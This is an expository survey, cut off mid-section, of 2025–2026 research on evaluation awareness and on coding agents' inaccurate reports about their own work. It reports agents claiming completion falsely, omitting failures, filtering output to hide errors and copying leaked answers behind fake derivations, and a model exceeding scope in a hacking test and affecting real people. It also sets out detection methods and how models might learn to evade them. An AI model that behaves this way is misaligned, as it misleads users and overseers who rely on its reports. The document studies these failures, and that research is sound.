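Comparing runs in which a model suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't is a poor way to find out whether suspicion changes its behavior. If the model suspects a test in 96 of 100 runs, only four are left for comparison. Suspicion is also more likely when a request is blatantly harmful, and a model should refuse those requests anyway. Suppose half of the requests are blatantly harmful, and a model mentions a test in 80 percent of those cases and 20 percent of the others. Whether or not it suspects a test, it refuses 90 percent of the blatantly harmful requests and 10 percent of the others. It will then refuse 74 percent of requests when it mentions a test and 26 percent when it doesn't, even though suspicion has no effect on its refusals.

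Researchers get better evidence by changing how much a model suspects it is being tested, but their results conflict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which reasoning about being evaluated made models take fewer covert actions, and a 2026 study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which such reasoning had little effect on open models' benchmark behaviour. In another 2026 experiment, models scored as safer after training on documents about how evaluations work, although the models never mentioned a test. If a model doesn't mention tests, that is therefore only weak evidence that its knowledge of them had no effect.

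Anthropic has tried suppressing a model's internal signs of suspicion that it is being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a web summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, this made the model cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. The increased cooperation could mean that some of the model's refusals were staged for evaluators, or that the suppression weakened refusal directly.

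In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) identified 5,000 neurons in the open model QwQ-32B that behaved differently when the model wrote about being tested, and held them at the level they usually have in other text. The model almost stopped mentioning tests, and it also refused less, even in comparisons where it hadn't mentioned a test before the intervention. The loss of the written remarks explained only 4 to 10 percent of the fall in refusals. Preserving the part of the neurons' output that promotes refusal reversed about half of the fall, while mentions of tests stayed rare. The results suggest that the same neurons contribute to both suspicion of being tested and refusal, so a drop in refusals after suppressing them doesn't prove that the model had been refusing for show.

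### When suspicion makes a model less careful

A model that suspects it is being tested can also take less care, if it concludes that nobody can get hurt. In a 2026 AISI test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 had real internet access and no cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

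In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also often acted against its own sound judgment, going ahead in situations where, when asked directly, it said that the action would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers and recommend treating bad behaviour as evidence of a fault even when the model reasons that the setting is simulated.

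Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason is improved training or awareness of being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Either could produce the same careful behaviour in a simulation, so more tests that the models can recognise won't settle the question.

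## What coding and research agents report about their own work

An agent's claims about its own work are often easier to check than its displays of caution, because the software that runs the agent logs the files it edits and the commands it runs. Few users read those logs. Most decide whether to accept the work by reading the agent's report, which is usually its last message. Several studies from 2026 compare these reports with the logs.

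### Complaints in 20,574 sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions in which developers used coding agents on real projects, either in an editor such as Cursor or at the command line with tools such as Claude Code. The language model GPT-5.4 read each session and picked out episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant. An episode counted only if the developer corrected the agent or objected. A second pass by the same model removed nearly half of the episodes, leaving 16,118. Two people checked 200 of these and judged 93 percent to be genuine.

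In about 23 percent of the episodes, the agent reported inaccurately on its own work. Only two problems were more common: breaking an explicit instruction (38 percent) and misreading what the developer wanted (27 percent). In one episode, a developer asked an agent to confirm that a task was complete and that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a column it needed.

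Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of problems per user message fell, while inaccurate reports made up a growing share of the problems. False reports could still have become rarer over that time. The difference between the two settings shows how. In editors there were about 13 problems per 100 user messages, and 20 percent of them involved an inaccurate report. At the command line there were about 5, and 27 percent did. That works out at roughly 2.7 inaccurate reports per 100 messages in editors and 1.4 at the command line, where the share was higher. (An agent at the command line may also do more work per message, so the rates aren't a fair contest between the two.)

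Command-line sessions made up more of the data in later months, which alone would lower the overall rate of problems and raise the share of inaccurate reports. When Tang and colleagues estimated the trend separately for each setting, the share rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant. It therefore isn't clear that agents' reports became less accurate relative to the rest of their work. The data also include only the false reports that a developer noticed and complained about.

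### What the disputed claims were about

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined the inaccurate reports that Tang and colleagues had identified. They kept cases where a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted it was wrong or corrected it. They compared each disputed claim with the record of the work and could classify 339 of them.

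| What was wrong | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent wrote "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong copy of the project |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent added four items to a list of six and reported a total of 14 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent said a tool never prints a certain message in test mode, and the user produced a test run that contained it |
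| Evidence from the wrong place | 8.3% | The agent reported its new version as "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for the old version |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some claims had more than one fault. In 110 of the overstatements, the agent presented the work as complete or correct when a required part was missing or still wrong. In another 71, it promised behaviour under a condition that the program didn't handle, and in 56 it treated an intermediate step as proof that the whole thing worked.

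Many of these claims accompanied real work. The agent in the first example had merged the changes and passed 225 tests before it wrote "Done". Passing the tests showed competence, but the tests did not check where the changes had gone. An agent that lists ten checks it never ran is a much cruder case.

The 69.3 percent figure covers only complaints that an agent conceded, so it excludes claims that the agent kept defending. Users also probably notice a broken feature sooner than a wrong count in the middle of a report, so overstated success may make up a smaller share of all false claims than of this sample.

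### A database repair that changed nothing

Yang and colleagues open with a case in which a program kept failing because its database tables didn't exist. When the user asked an agent to fix it, the agent added instructions to create the tables when the program starts, and reported that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program look for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors.

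The agent re-examined the routine that was supposed to create the tables only after the user complained. The routine split the database commands into chunks and discarded every chunk that began with a comment. All of them did, so it created no tables.

The agent had added the instructions, but it went from "I added a step that should create the tables" to "the tables will exist" without checking. It could have reported accurately that the step was in place and that nobody had yet checked for the tables, and the user would then have known what to test. The stronger claim made the repair look finished without making it work, so it fits the definition of a display. The record doesn't show why the agent made the claim, and the agent may have believed it.

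### How common unfaithful reports are

Yang and colleagues sampled coding-agent sessions at random to estimate how often this happens without relying on complaints. They drew 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of logs, took one report from each where they could, and kept 435. Of these reports, 162 (37 percent) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. About a fifth of the individual claims were unfaithful, as calculated from the published error rates of FaithDetector, their automatic checker.

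With 435 reports, chance alone gives the 37 percent a margin of about 4.5 points either way. The way the researchers chose and labelled the reports matters more:

- A claim counted as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went beyond what the record established. Claims of the second kind may still turn out to be true.
- A missing test was not enough to condemn a claim. One agent reported that an installation command had created a certain file. It hadn't looked for the file afterwards, but the command normally creates it, so the annotators accepted the claim. A stricter rule would have given a higher figure.
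- Claims that the annotators couldn't settle did not count as unfaithful, which lowers the figure.
- One author labelled the reports and another verified the labels. Two people labelling independently would have been a better safeguard against shared mistakes.
- The developers had agreed to publish their logs, and sessions that they abandoned may have left none. The worst failures could therefore be missing.

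Also, about 83 percent of the sessions in SWE-chat come from one product, Claude Code, so the result is weak evidence about other companies' agents. Tang and colleagues took part of their data from SWE-chat, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

### Reports that contradict the agent's own records

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark, applies a narrower test to a wider range of models. Coding agents were asked to build new AI agents, add features to existing ones, or improve an existing one's score. The researchers then compared each coding agent's final report with records of its actions, the work it delivered and the feedback it received. They counted a report as unsupported only if these records contradicted its claim of completion.

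| Final reports | Building a new agent | Improving an agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 42 | 19 |
| Claimed completion | 23 | 17 |
| Claimed completion and contradicted by the records | 6 | 3 |
| Admitted partial completion or failure | 19 | 2 |
| Admitted this and contradicted by the records | 0 | 0 |

Nine of the 61 reports were unsupported, all of them among the 40 that claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure were unsupported, but this difference means less than it seems to, because the audit was designed to find false claims of completion, and a report that admits failure is unlikely to contain one.

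In one of the nine cases, a coding agent running on Qwen3.6 had built a research agent to look into questions on the web and write up the results with citations. The coding agent said the system was complete and validated, and that every citation led to a source. One round earlier, the judge had given each of the system's two trial reports 5 points out of 100 and had found no matching citations. In another case, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for the final version of a program although it had never run the file it delivered.

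The agents that these coding agents delivered also made false claims. In 13 of the 33 runs where a coding agent added features to an existing product, the product then reported outcomes that contradicted its own logs or files. One product said it had applied a change to the user's files exactly once, when it hadn't applied it at all.

An accurate report could still badly mislead a customer. In 11 of the runs that built new agents, the agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples available during development, but these 11 agents averaged 9.9 on new cases. Wang and colleagues did not penalize a report when the delivered agent failed those new cases, so their figure of nine counts only false statements.

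### What reports leave out

An agent can mislead without making a false statement. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared reports in SWE-chat with the agents' logs and found that a report mentioned about one action in eleven. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. Leaving out most actions isn't worrying in itself, because a summary should be shorter than the log.

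They also asked whether reports describe what the agent did or what it had said it would do. They reduced the plan *P*, the log *L* and the report *R* to sequences of six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then calculated

$$\text{repair} = \frac{\text{LCS}(R, P)}{|R|} - \frac{\text{LCS}(R, L)}{|R|}$$

where LCS is the length of the longest series of actions that appears in the same order in both sequences, and |*R*| is the length of the report. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but only reads and edits. If it reports all three steps, the report matches the plan completely and the log two-thirds of the way, so repair is one third.

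The median repair was zero, so reports in general did not resemble the plan more than the work. But the further agents departed from their plans, the more their reports tended to resemble the original plan rather than the work (correlation 0.55). Part of this could be an artefact, because both measures use the log. If the software miscategorised a logged action, the agent would seem to have left its plan and the report would seem to match the log less well.

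The automatic check in the same study was unreliable. A model judge found 35.3 percent of the claims unsupported, but when a person checked 99 of its verdicts, the two agreed only 56 percent of the time, mostly because the judge had accepted claims that the person rejected. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the 35.3 percent figure. It is close to Yang and colleagues' 37 percent only by coincidence, because theirs is a share of reports rather than claims. The hand-checked cases are more informative. In one, an agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the test files and never run them.

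Whether an agent mentions a problem depends partly on whether something prompts it to. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models repair tasks and then broke the working environment, for example by making the program's files impossible to edit. When only outside help could fix the fault, the agents had seen enough to know this in nearly 99 percent of runs, after seven or eight steps on average. They still made an average of 39 more attempts, which were real effort but useless, and a third of the runs continued to the 80-step limit.

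Chen and colleagues then gave the agents a form for requesting help. The share of runs that reached the limit fell from 34 to 7 percent, and the share of final reports in which the agent named the fault and cited evidence for it rose by 38 percentage points. According to a model judge, agents described the obstacle fully in 99.7 percent of the completed forms but gave an incomplete account of their own progress in 36 percent. The form covered the obstacle and the help needed. Chen and colleagues recommend that such forms also cover saved changes, unfinished work and what the agent has verified.

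OpenAI described a related weakness in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* in November 2026. The two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions, so the models were evidently able to report many of the obstacles they left out.

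### Apparent-success-seeking

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for research and programming, and found that they oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. In April 2026, Greenblatt argued that many such failures have a common source. Greenblatt calls the tendency apparent-success-seeking.

In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks in parallel and to make the tasks interruptible. The model wrote new versions of most functions, but the program went on using the old ones. It didn't make the tasks interruptible, and it did no testing. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions "for backward compatibility". When Greenblatt asked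 directly whether it had done the conversion, it said no.

Research work had similar gaps. In a small project to reproduce a published paper, Opus 4.5 often skipped substantial parts of the work and didn't mention it. In another case, an AI built a set of questions that were supposed to take several steps to answer, but included the result of an intermediate step in each question. It presented a neat sample without mentioning the flaw, but identified it as soon as Greenblatt asked whether there were any issues.

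Greenblatt mainly blames how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. The models tended to skip the parts they were most likely to get wrong and whose absence was hard to see. If a grader penalises visible failures but misses omissions, silently skipping those parts earns more reward than trying them. The incentive is the same as in Lang and colleagues' example of a software-installing agent, where skipping the job never produced an error message. Greenblatt also found that misleading write-ups sometimes convinced other AI models reviewing the work. Similar write-ups could win reward from a model judge in training.

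Some of the early stopping may have a different cause. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it ran out of room for more text, and Greenblatt suggests that training may have penalised long runs or cut them off. A model could learn to stop early this way even if its reports had never impressed a grader. That would not explain why it describes unfinished work as finished.

This account comes from one user's experience and has no counts or comparison group. Greenblatt says the usage was unusual because it involved very difficult tasks, often outside ordinary software engineering, and agents that worked for long periods without supervision. Greenblatt expects people who work closely with an agent on typical programming tasks to see much less of this. Yang and colleagues' sample suggests that unfaithful claims are also common in ordinary use, though many in the sample are milder than an undelivered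 conversion.

Greenblatt estimated about a 70 percent chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, by April 2027, and about a 45 percent chance that it would almost disappear. Both forecasts are for tasks as hard for the models of that time as Greenblatt's tasks were for Opus 4.6. Greenblatt thought similar problems would very likely persist in work where experts disagree and no program can check the answer.

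### Error, lost context, limited ability or learned display

A false report can have several causes, and it helps to ask what the agent had already seen when it wrote the report.

In the database case, the agent had seen nothing that contradicted its claim, so honest error is enough to explain it. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a similar mistake. A program was ignoring requests to send its waiting output immediately. An agent changed the program to send output after every write, but it still ignored the requests. The official test passed because it checked only whether output had been sent at some point, and the agent reported a fix. A human programmer could easily have made the same mistake.

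Other inaccurate reports result from lost or muddled context. In AgentSWE, GPT-5.5 described improvements it had really made in the fourth round, but the benchmark had kept the third-round version, which scored higher, so the report was about the wrong version. Tang and colleagues attributed only 4 percent of all their episodes to lost context, but they couldn't determine a cause for about half of the inaccurate reports.

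An agent may also misunderstand the evidence it has. One of the agents that Yang and colleagues studied ran a program that checks code for errors, filtered the output to a summary line, and reported "All clean". The line showed that the check had run and changed nothing. The agent may not have known that the same line can appear when the check finds errors.

None of these explanations easily fits cases where the agent had just received clear evidence against its report, so these cases are the best candidates for a learned display. The agent that built the web-research system had just received the judge's feedback about the system's citations. Another agent in Greenblatt's essay ran a script to set up some computers, got error messages showing that the script had failed, and reported that the task was done. When Greenblatt later asked about the computers, the agent acknowledged the failure.

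Even so, the records don't show that training rewarded such reports. The agents may have picked up the style from people's descriptions of finished work, which usually list achievements. Tang and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that current rewards favour working code and messages that announce completion, while honest reporting is harder to measure. Neither they nor the other teams compared agents trained with different rewards.

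Honest mistakes in an agent's report should sometimes make its work sound worse than it is, while a habit that training had rewarded should make it sound better. User complaints can't distinguish the two, because users rarely object when an agent undersells its work. A fairer test would count errors in both directions in a random sample of reports.

### What an admission shows

When Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 "did you complete the full instructions?", it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. This is hard to reconcile with a consistent policy of deceiving the user, since a model with that policy would be expected to keep claiming it had finished. It also counts against limited ability as the explanation, because the model could evidently compare its work with the instructions.

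An admission made in response to a question is weaker evidence about what the model was doing when it wrote the report. The question gives the model a specific reason to review its work, and it may not have reviewed it that way before. In the database case, the agent found the fault only by investigating again after the complaint, so its admission doesn't show what it knew earlier. The failed setup script is different, because the error messages were in the log before the agent reported success.

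Questions can also prompt false admissions. Greenblatt says that when users ask an AI to look for issues, it sometimes takes the request as a hint that there is one. In one case, it kept asking where the problem was when there was none. Suppose 37 of 100 reports contain an unfaithful claim. If an agent, when asked, admits a problem in 90 percent of those reports and 30 percent of the others, it would make about 52 admissions, of which about 33 would be correct.

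Nobody can calculate the real figures from these studies, because Yang and colleagues included disputed claims only if the agent had conceded them, and Greenblatt describes cases in which the work was incomplete. To test how informative an admission is, a researcher would have to ask the agent the same question after both finished and unfinished work. The researcher could also ask a second copy of the model, given only the log. If that copy identified the omissions as often as the first agent admitted them, the admissions would not be evidence that the first agent had known about the omissions when it wrote its report.

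## Detecting displays and training them away

An investigator can test a suspected display by comparing the agent's report with the record of its work, removing or altering the step that may be for show, or changing what the rater sees or rewards. A positive result means something different in each test.

| Positive result | What it shows about function | What it shows about cause | Main source of false alarms |
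|---|---|---|---|
| The record doesn't support the report | The claim gives the reader false or unsupported information | Nothing by itself, since an honest mistake looks the same | True claims that the record doesn't confirm |
| The result stays the same without the step | The step made no difference to that result | Nothing, since text written out of habit can be just as idle | Steps that repeat others, or that the model would have replaced |
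| The display changes with the audience or grading rule | Nothing, since useful work can also depend on the audience | The model responds to what it believes about its rater | Sensible adjustments to what a reader needs |

### Comparing reports with records

Yang and colleagues, who found unfaithful claims in 37 percent of the coding agents' reports they sampled, also built a program called FaithDetector to detect such claims automatically. It receives a complete report and the session log up to that point, but nothing that happened afterward, such as a user's complaint. It picks out the claims it can check, compares each with the log, and labels it faithful or unfaithful, with evidence and reasons. The faults that Yang and colleagues had found in disputed reports guide these checks. For example, FaithDetector checks whether a test result belongs to the version that the report names.

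Yang and colleagues tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports, treating their own annotations as the correct answers. As a baseline, they gave the language model GPT-6 Astra the same reports and logs and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flagged claims that were unfaithful (precision) | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Share of unfaithful claims that it flagged (recall) | 87.0% | 59.7% |
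| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

The F1 score combines precision, *P*, and recall, *R*:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for unfaithful claims (88.9 percent for FaithDetector) and faithful ones (97.2 percent). FaithDetector's lead of about 13 points has a 95 percent confidence interval of 9.7 to 15.5. The comparison doesn't show which part of the procedure produced the lead. FaithDetector checked the claims one by one, while the baseline could skip a claim, which counted as not flagging it.

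In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the user had to press a button to load more items. FaithDetector caught this false claim, which the baseline missed. It also raised a false alarm when an agent said that an installation command had created a file, which that command normally does.

FaithDetector depends on complete logs. Yang and colleagues scored it only on claims that they could settle from the log, so its accuracy on poorly documented work is unknown. An agent can also keep information out of the log. The agent that reported "All clean" after checking some code had first filtered the output down to a summary line, which hid any errors. FaithDetector also checks only what a report claims, so it misses failures that the report leaves out.

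### How often a flag is right

Whether a reader should believe a flag depends on how common bad reports are. Suppose a check catches 90 percent of bad reports and wrongly flags 10 percent of good ones. If a share *b* of all reports is bad, the probability that a flagged report really is bad is

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.9\,b}{0.9\,b + 0.1\,(1 - b)}$$

For 1,000 reports, the check gives these results:

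| | 37% of reports are bad | 5% of reports are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad reports flagged | 333 | 45 |
| Good reports flagged | 63 | 95 |
| Flags that are right | 84% | 32% |
| Unflagged reports that are bad | 6% | 0.6% |

As agents become more honest, a larger share of the same check's flags are false alarms, even though the check hasn't become worse. If 5 percent of reports are bad, the check would have to flag only 1 percent of good reports for about 83 percent of its flags to be correct.

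The 10 percent in this example is realistic. FaithDetector's published error rates imply that it wrongly flags about 2 percent of faithful claims. The reports contained about six scored claims each, so if its errors are independent, it would wrongly flag at least one claim in about 13 percent of reports with six faithful claims.

A flag that is right a third of the time can still be worth following up, because a reader can often check it by looking at one line of the log. In the disputed cases that Yang and colleagues traced, resolving an unfaithful claim took a further 4.3 user messages on average and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time.

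### Removing or altering a step of reasoning

Logs show which commands an agent ran, but not which parts of its written reasoning affected its answer. To find out, researchers change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Deleting one step at a time often has no measurable effect, according to *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), which removes groups of steps instead. One reason is that a model may make the same point three times, so deleting one instance doesn't change the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found that 37 percent of a MiniMax model's steps were necessary by a removal test, and calculated that threefold redundancy could account for that figure.

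Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, deal with redundancy by testing each step twice. They slightly change the numbers in a step and measure how far this lowers the model's confidence in its original answer. They do this once with the earlier reasoning intact, which tests whether the step is necessary, and once with the numbers in the earlier reasoning changed as well, which tests whether the step can support the answer without them. The True Thinking Score is the average size of the two effects:

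$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{altered}}|\right)$$

Suppose a model does a sum correctly and then checks it. Altering the check lowers the model's confidence only from 95 to 94 percent, because the original sum is still there. When the original sum is altered, the model's confidence is 70 percent with the check intact and 30 percent with the check altered too. The score is the average of the two differences, 0.01 and 0.40, which is 0.205. A test of necessity alone would have given 0.01 and made the check seem to have almost no effect.

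On the MATH problems, about 35 percent of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60 percent of those written by the smaller Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative. In another model, Nemotron3-Super-120B, removing the lower-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. This suggests that the tiny effects of low-scoring steps do not add up to a large one in that model.

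In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) resample a model's reasoning instead of altering the text. They stop the model after each step, let it continue 50 times, and count how often it reaches its original answer. A step's importance is how much it changes that share. In a geometry problem, a model wrote two similar remarks about a possible mistake in its setup. One made no difference, while the other exposed a wrong sign and raised the probability of the original answer from about 52 to 94 percent.

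This method also produces false alarms. A capable model that works through a logical expression may reach the right answer from every starting point, so every step scores zero. But the model may still have to calculate each part of the expression, and would write an equivalent step if someone removed the original. A necessary step can therefore score zero, because the score measures only whether that step changed the answer the model was likely to reach.

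Reading the reasoning is a poor substitute for these tests. Du and colleagues trained models to predict from the text which steps had changed the probability of the answer by more than 10 points. Among the 0.5 percent of steps that the better models ranked most important, 55 to 60 percent had this effect when the final answer was wrong, but only 8 to 16 percent did when it was right. Model judges without this training did much worse overall. A model judge that rewards reasoning for looking useful will therefore often reward the wrong steps.

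### When a test makes idle text look useful

Interfering with a model's reasoning can also change its answer for reasons unrelated to the reasoning's content. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that decide whether to intervene or hold back. Cutting their reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Some of the effect therefore came from disturbing the usual format. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought decisions closer to the original ones than the filler did, so the content also had some influence.

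In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) compared editing the text with changing a model's internal activity. Qwen3-4B had to follow a chain of invented facts and state each intermediate result. When they replaced one of these results in the text, the model switched to the answer that followed from the replacement 88.2 percent of the time. When they left the text alone and inserted the internal activity that belonged to the replacement, it switched 76.9 percent of the time.

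Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the stated steps matter, since a model can react to an inconsistency in its transcript. But replacing the internal activity for the original fact in the prompt changed the answer in only 83 percent of cases, so their method probably misses some real effects, which may explain part of the gap between the two methods' results.

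Replacing the entire chain of thought instead tests whether the task requires written reasoning. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that if the replacement doesn't depend on what the model wrote, accuracy falls to the best that this kind of network could achieve on the task without its reasoning, however the developer trained it. A large fall therefore shows that the task requires written reasoning, but a model could still have padded that reasoning with idle steps.

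### Finding shortcuts behind a full derivation

A written derivation can also hide where an answer came from. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained models on math problems whose prompts contained the correct answer disguised as a problem ID. The models learned to copy the answer and write a plausible derivation around it. On a problem about triangles in a cube, one model wrote a wrong result and appeared to correct itself before giving the leaked answer, although it could have given that answer early in its reasoning.

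Wang and colleagues detect such cases with a truncation test called TRACE. They cut a response's reasoning off at various points, make the model answer at once, and record the average reward, $\bar{r}$, after each fraction, *f*, of the text. The score is the area under the resulting curve:

$$\text{TRACE score} = \int_0^1 \bar{r}(f)\, df$$

Suppose a model solving a problem honestly would earn 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1 if stopped after 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of its reasoning. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.275 under the curve. A model that has found the leaked answer might earn 0.6, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1, for an area of 0.925. TRACE flags responses whose area is above the model's average before reinforcement learning.

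To find out which responses depended on a shortcut, Wang and colleagues removed the loophole. When the loophole was a leaked answer, they replaced it with a wrong one and checked whether the model failed. Another loophole was a grader that accepted any negative number as correct, so they regraded the same responses with a correct one.

In one test with leaked mathematics answers, TRACE reached an F1 score of nearly 1, while a much larger model that read the full reasoning levelled off at about 0.7. On programming problems that came with a solution, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the model that read the reasoning scored below 0.1. TRACE can also help find an unknown loophole. When a language model compared high-scoring responses with low-scoring ones, it correctly identified the problem IDs as the leak.

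False alarms occur mainly when a question is so easy that the model knows the answer early. DeepSeek-R1 answered many general-knowledge questions correctly before it had written any reasoning, and TRACE would give those responses a high score too. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring how much a model overthinks on questions without loopholes and raising the threshold accordingly, but they leave this correction for later work.

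*Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) compares early answers with the model's own final answer, so it also works when no reward is available. On 50 arithmetic problems, it clearly separated ordinary solutions from solutions with a hint. Du and colleagues found a similar effect with their resampling method when they asked a small model whether the writer of an anecdote was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58 percent of its responses contained at least one consequential step of reasoning, compared with 15 percent when the prompt suggested an answer. These tests detect early commitment whatever its cause. To attribute it to a hint, a researcher has to change the hint, as Wang and colleagues did.

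### Changing what the rater sees or rewards

None of these tests shows whether a model is writing for an audience. A researcher can investigate that by keeping the task the same and changing the audience. Suppose an agent runs three checks both times, but reports three to a reader who has its log and six to a reader who has only the report. The extra claims depend on what the reader can see, and the log shows they are false.

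The researcher has to measure the agent's work as well as its claims, because an honest agent may sensibly explain more to someone who can't see the log. Changing the grading rule causes a similar problem, because an agent told that reviewers want evidence of testing may add it just to follow instructions. Højmark and colleagues' test avoids this by giving the grader and the other party opposite preferences. A researcher could apply the same design to displays of effort.

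A positive result is the most direct evidence about cause that an experimenter can get without retraining the model, but it concerns the model's current behaviour and doesn't prove that past rewards created the display. A negative result doesn't rule out a display. If raters rewarded long lists of checks for months, the model may write them regardless of who is reading or what the stated rule is.

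A model's reasoning can help developers decide where to apply the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tracks "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded or rewarded. If a model does this often on one kind of task, developers have a good reason to vary the grading rule there.

### Filtering training with a probe

Developers can try to prevent displays by improving the rater, for example with rater-aware training or a repaired model judge. They can also use a detector to decide which outputs earn a reward, but a model can then learn to satisfy the detector. Wang and colleagues expect that if developers penalised high TRACE scores, models would learn to cheat in ways that show up only once the reasoning is complete.

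Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, tried to remove reasoning that continues after the answer is settled. They first used forced answering to find the earliest point at which a model could give the correct answer, and trained a probe to recognise the text after that point. They then trained models with reinforcement learning on four kinds of task. For each problem, the model wrote eight solutions, and an automatic check gave each one a reward, *r*. The probe scored the same solutions, and the training replaced *r* with

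$$\tilde{r} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } \bar{p} < \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the solution's average probe score and τ is a threshold. A correct solution with too much late text therefore earned nothing. The probe read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training couldn't lower its score merely by changing its own internal activity. The method is called ProFIL.

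The table compares ProFIL with ordinary training. The probe column gives the share of solutions flagged for late text. For tool use, it gives the average share of planning blocks flagged.

| Task | Flagged by the probe | Accuracy | Characters of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school arithmetic | 0.6% → 0% | 77.8% → 83.0% | 2,351 → 1,895 |
| Programming | 26.7% → 7.6% | 21.4% → 18.3% | 12,382 → 11,875 |
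| Tool use | 52.7% → 46.8% | 52.9% → 55.9% | 1,248 → 1,018 |
| General knowledge | 1.6% → 0.8% | 62.4% → 62.4% | 4,973 → 5,240 |

Parekh and Goyal report that late text fell by 11 to 100 percent, but the 100 percent figure is a drop from three flagged solutions out of 500 to none. The strongest result is in programming, where flagged solutions fell from 35 out of 131 to 10.

The ProFIL paper also reports that accuracy stayed the same or improved. For programming, that claim is based on the best result during training, which rose from 30 to 37 percent. At the end of training, the model trained with ProFIL solved four fewer of the 131 problems than the one trained the ordinary way. Such a small difference could easily be due to chance, and so could the gains on other tasks, because each condition had only one training run.

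There is still reason to expect some loss. Wrong solutions earn no reward anyway, so the filter can only take reward away from correct ones. It also penalises checks made after a correct answer, even though the answer's correctness is still uncertain when the model checks it. Training a model to skip those checks could also make it skip checks that would have caught errors.

Because the same probe shaped the training and measured the result, Parekh and Goyal also asked GPT-4.1 to judge programming solutions without showing it the probe's scores. It rated 49 percent of the ordinary solutions and 73 percent of ProFIL's as faithful. Solutions with a lot of late text often restarted the derivation under a heading such as "Approach" or "Explanation", but no ProFIL solution did this.

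Penalising length alone worked less well. On the programming problems, a length penalty produced shorter reasoning than ProFIL did, but the probe flagged 37.4 percent of the solutions, more than after ordinary training. The model had apparently cut useful reasoning and kept the repetition.

The ordinary reward in these runs came from automatic checks of the answer, so the late text could not earn reward by impressing a rater during this training. ProFIL removes text based on its effect on the answer, regardless of what led the model to write it.

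Other methods train models using the causal importance of each reasoning step. Zhao and colleagues retrained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 of its own solutions with the lowest-scoring half of the steps removed. They report a 66 percent reduction in reasoning length on MATH, but their results table shows a fall from 732 to 488 tokens, or one third. Accuracy stayed at 88 percent. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) gives each step credit according to how much the model's confidence in its answer changes when researchers interfere with the parameters involved in that step.

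### Rewarding honest confessions

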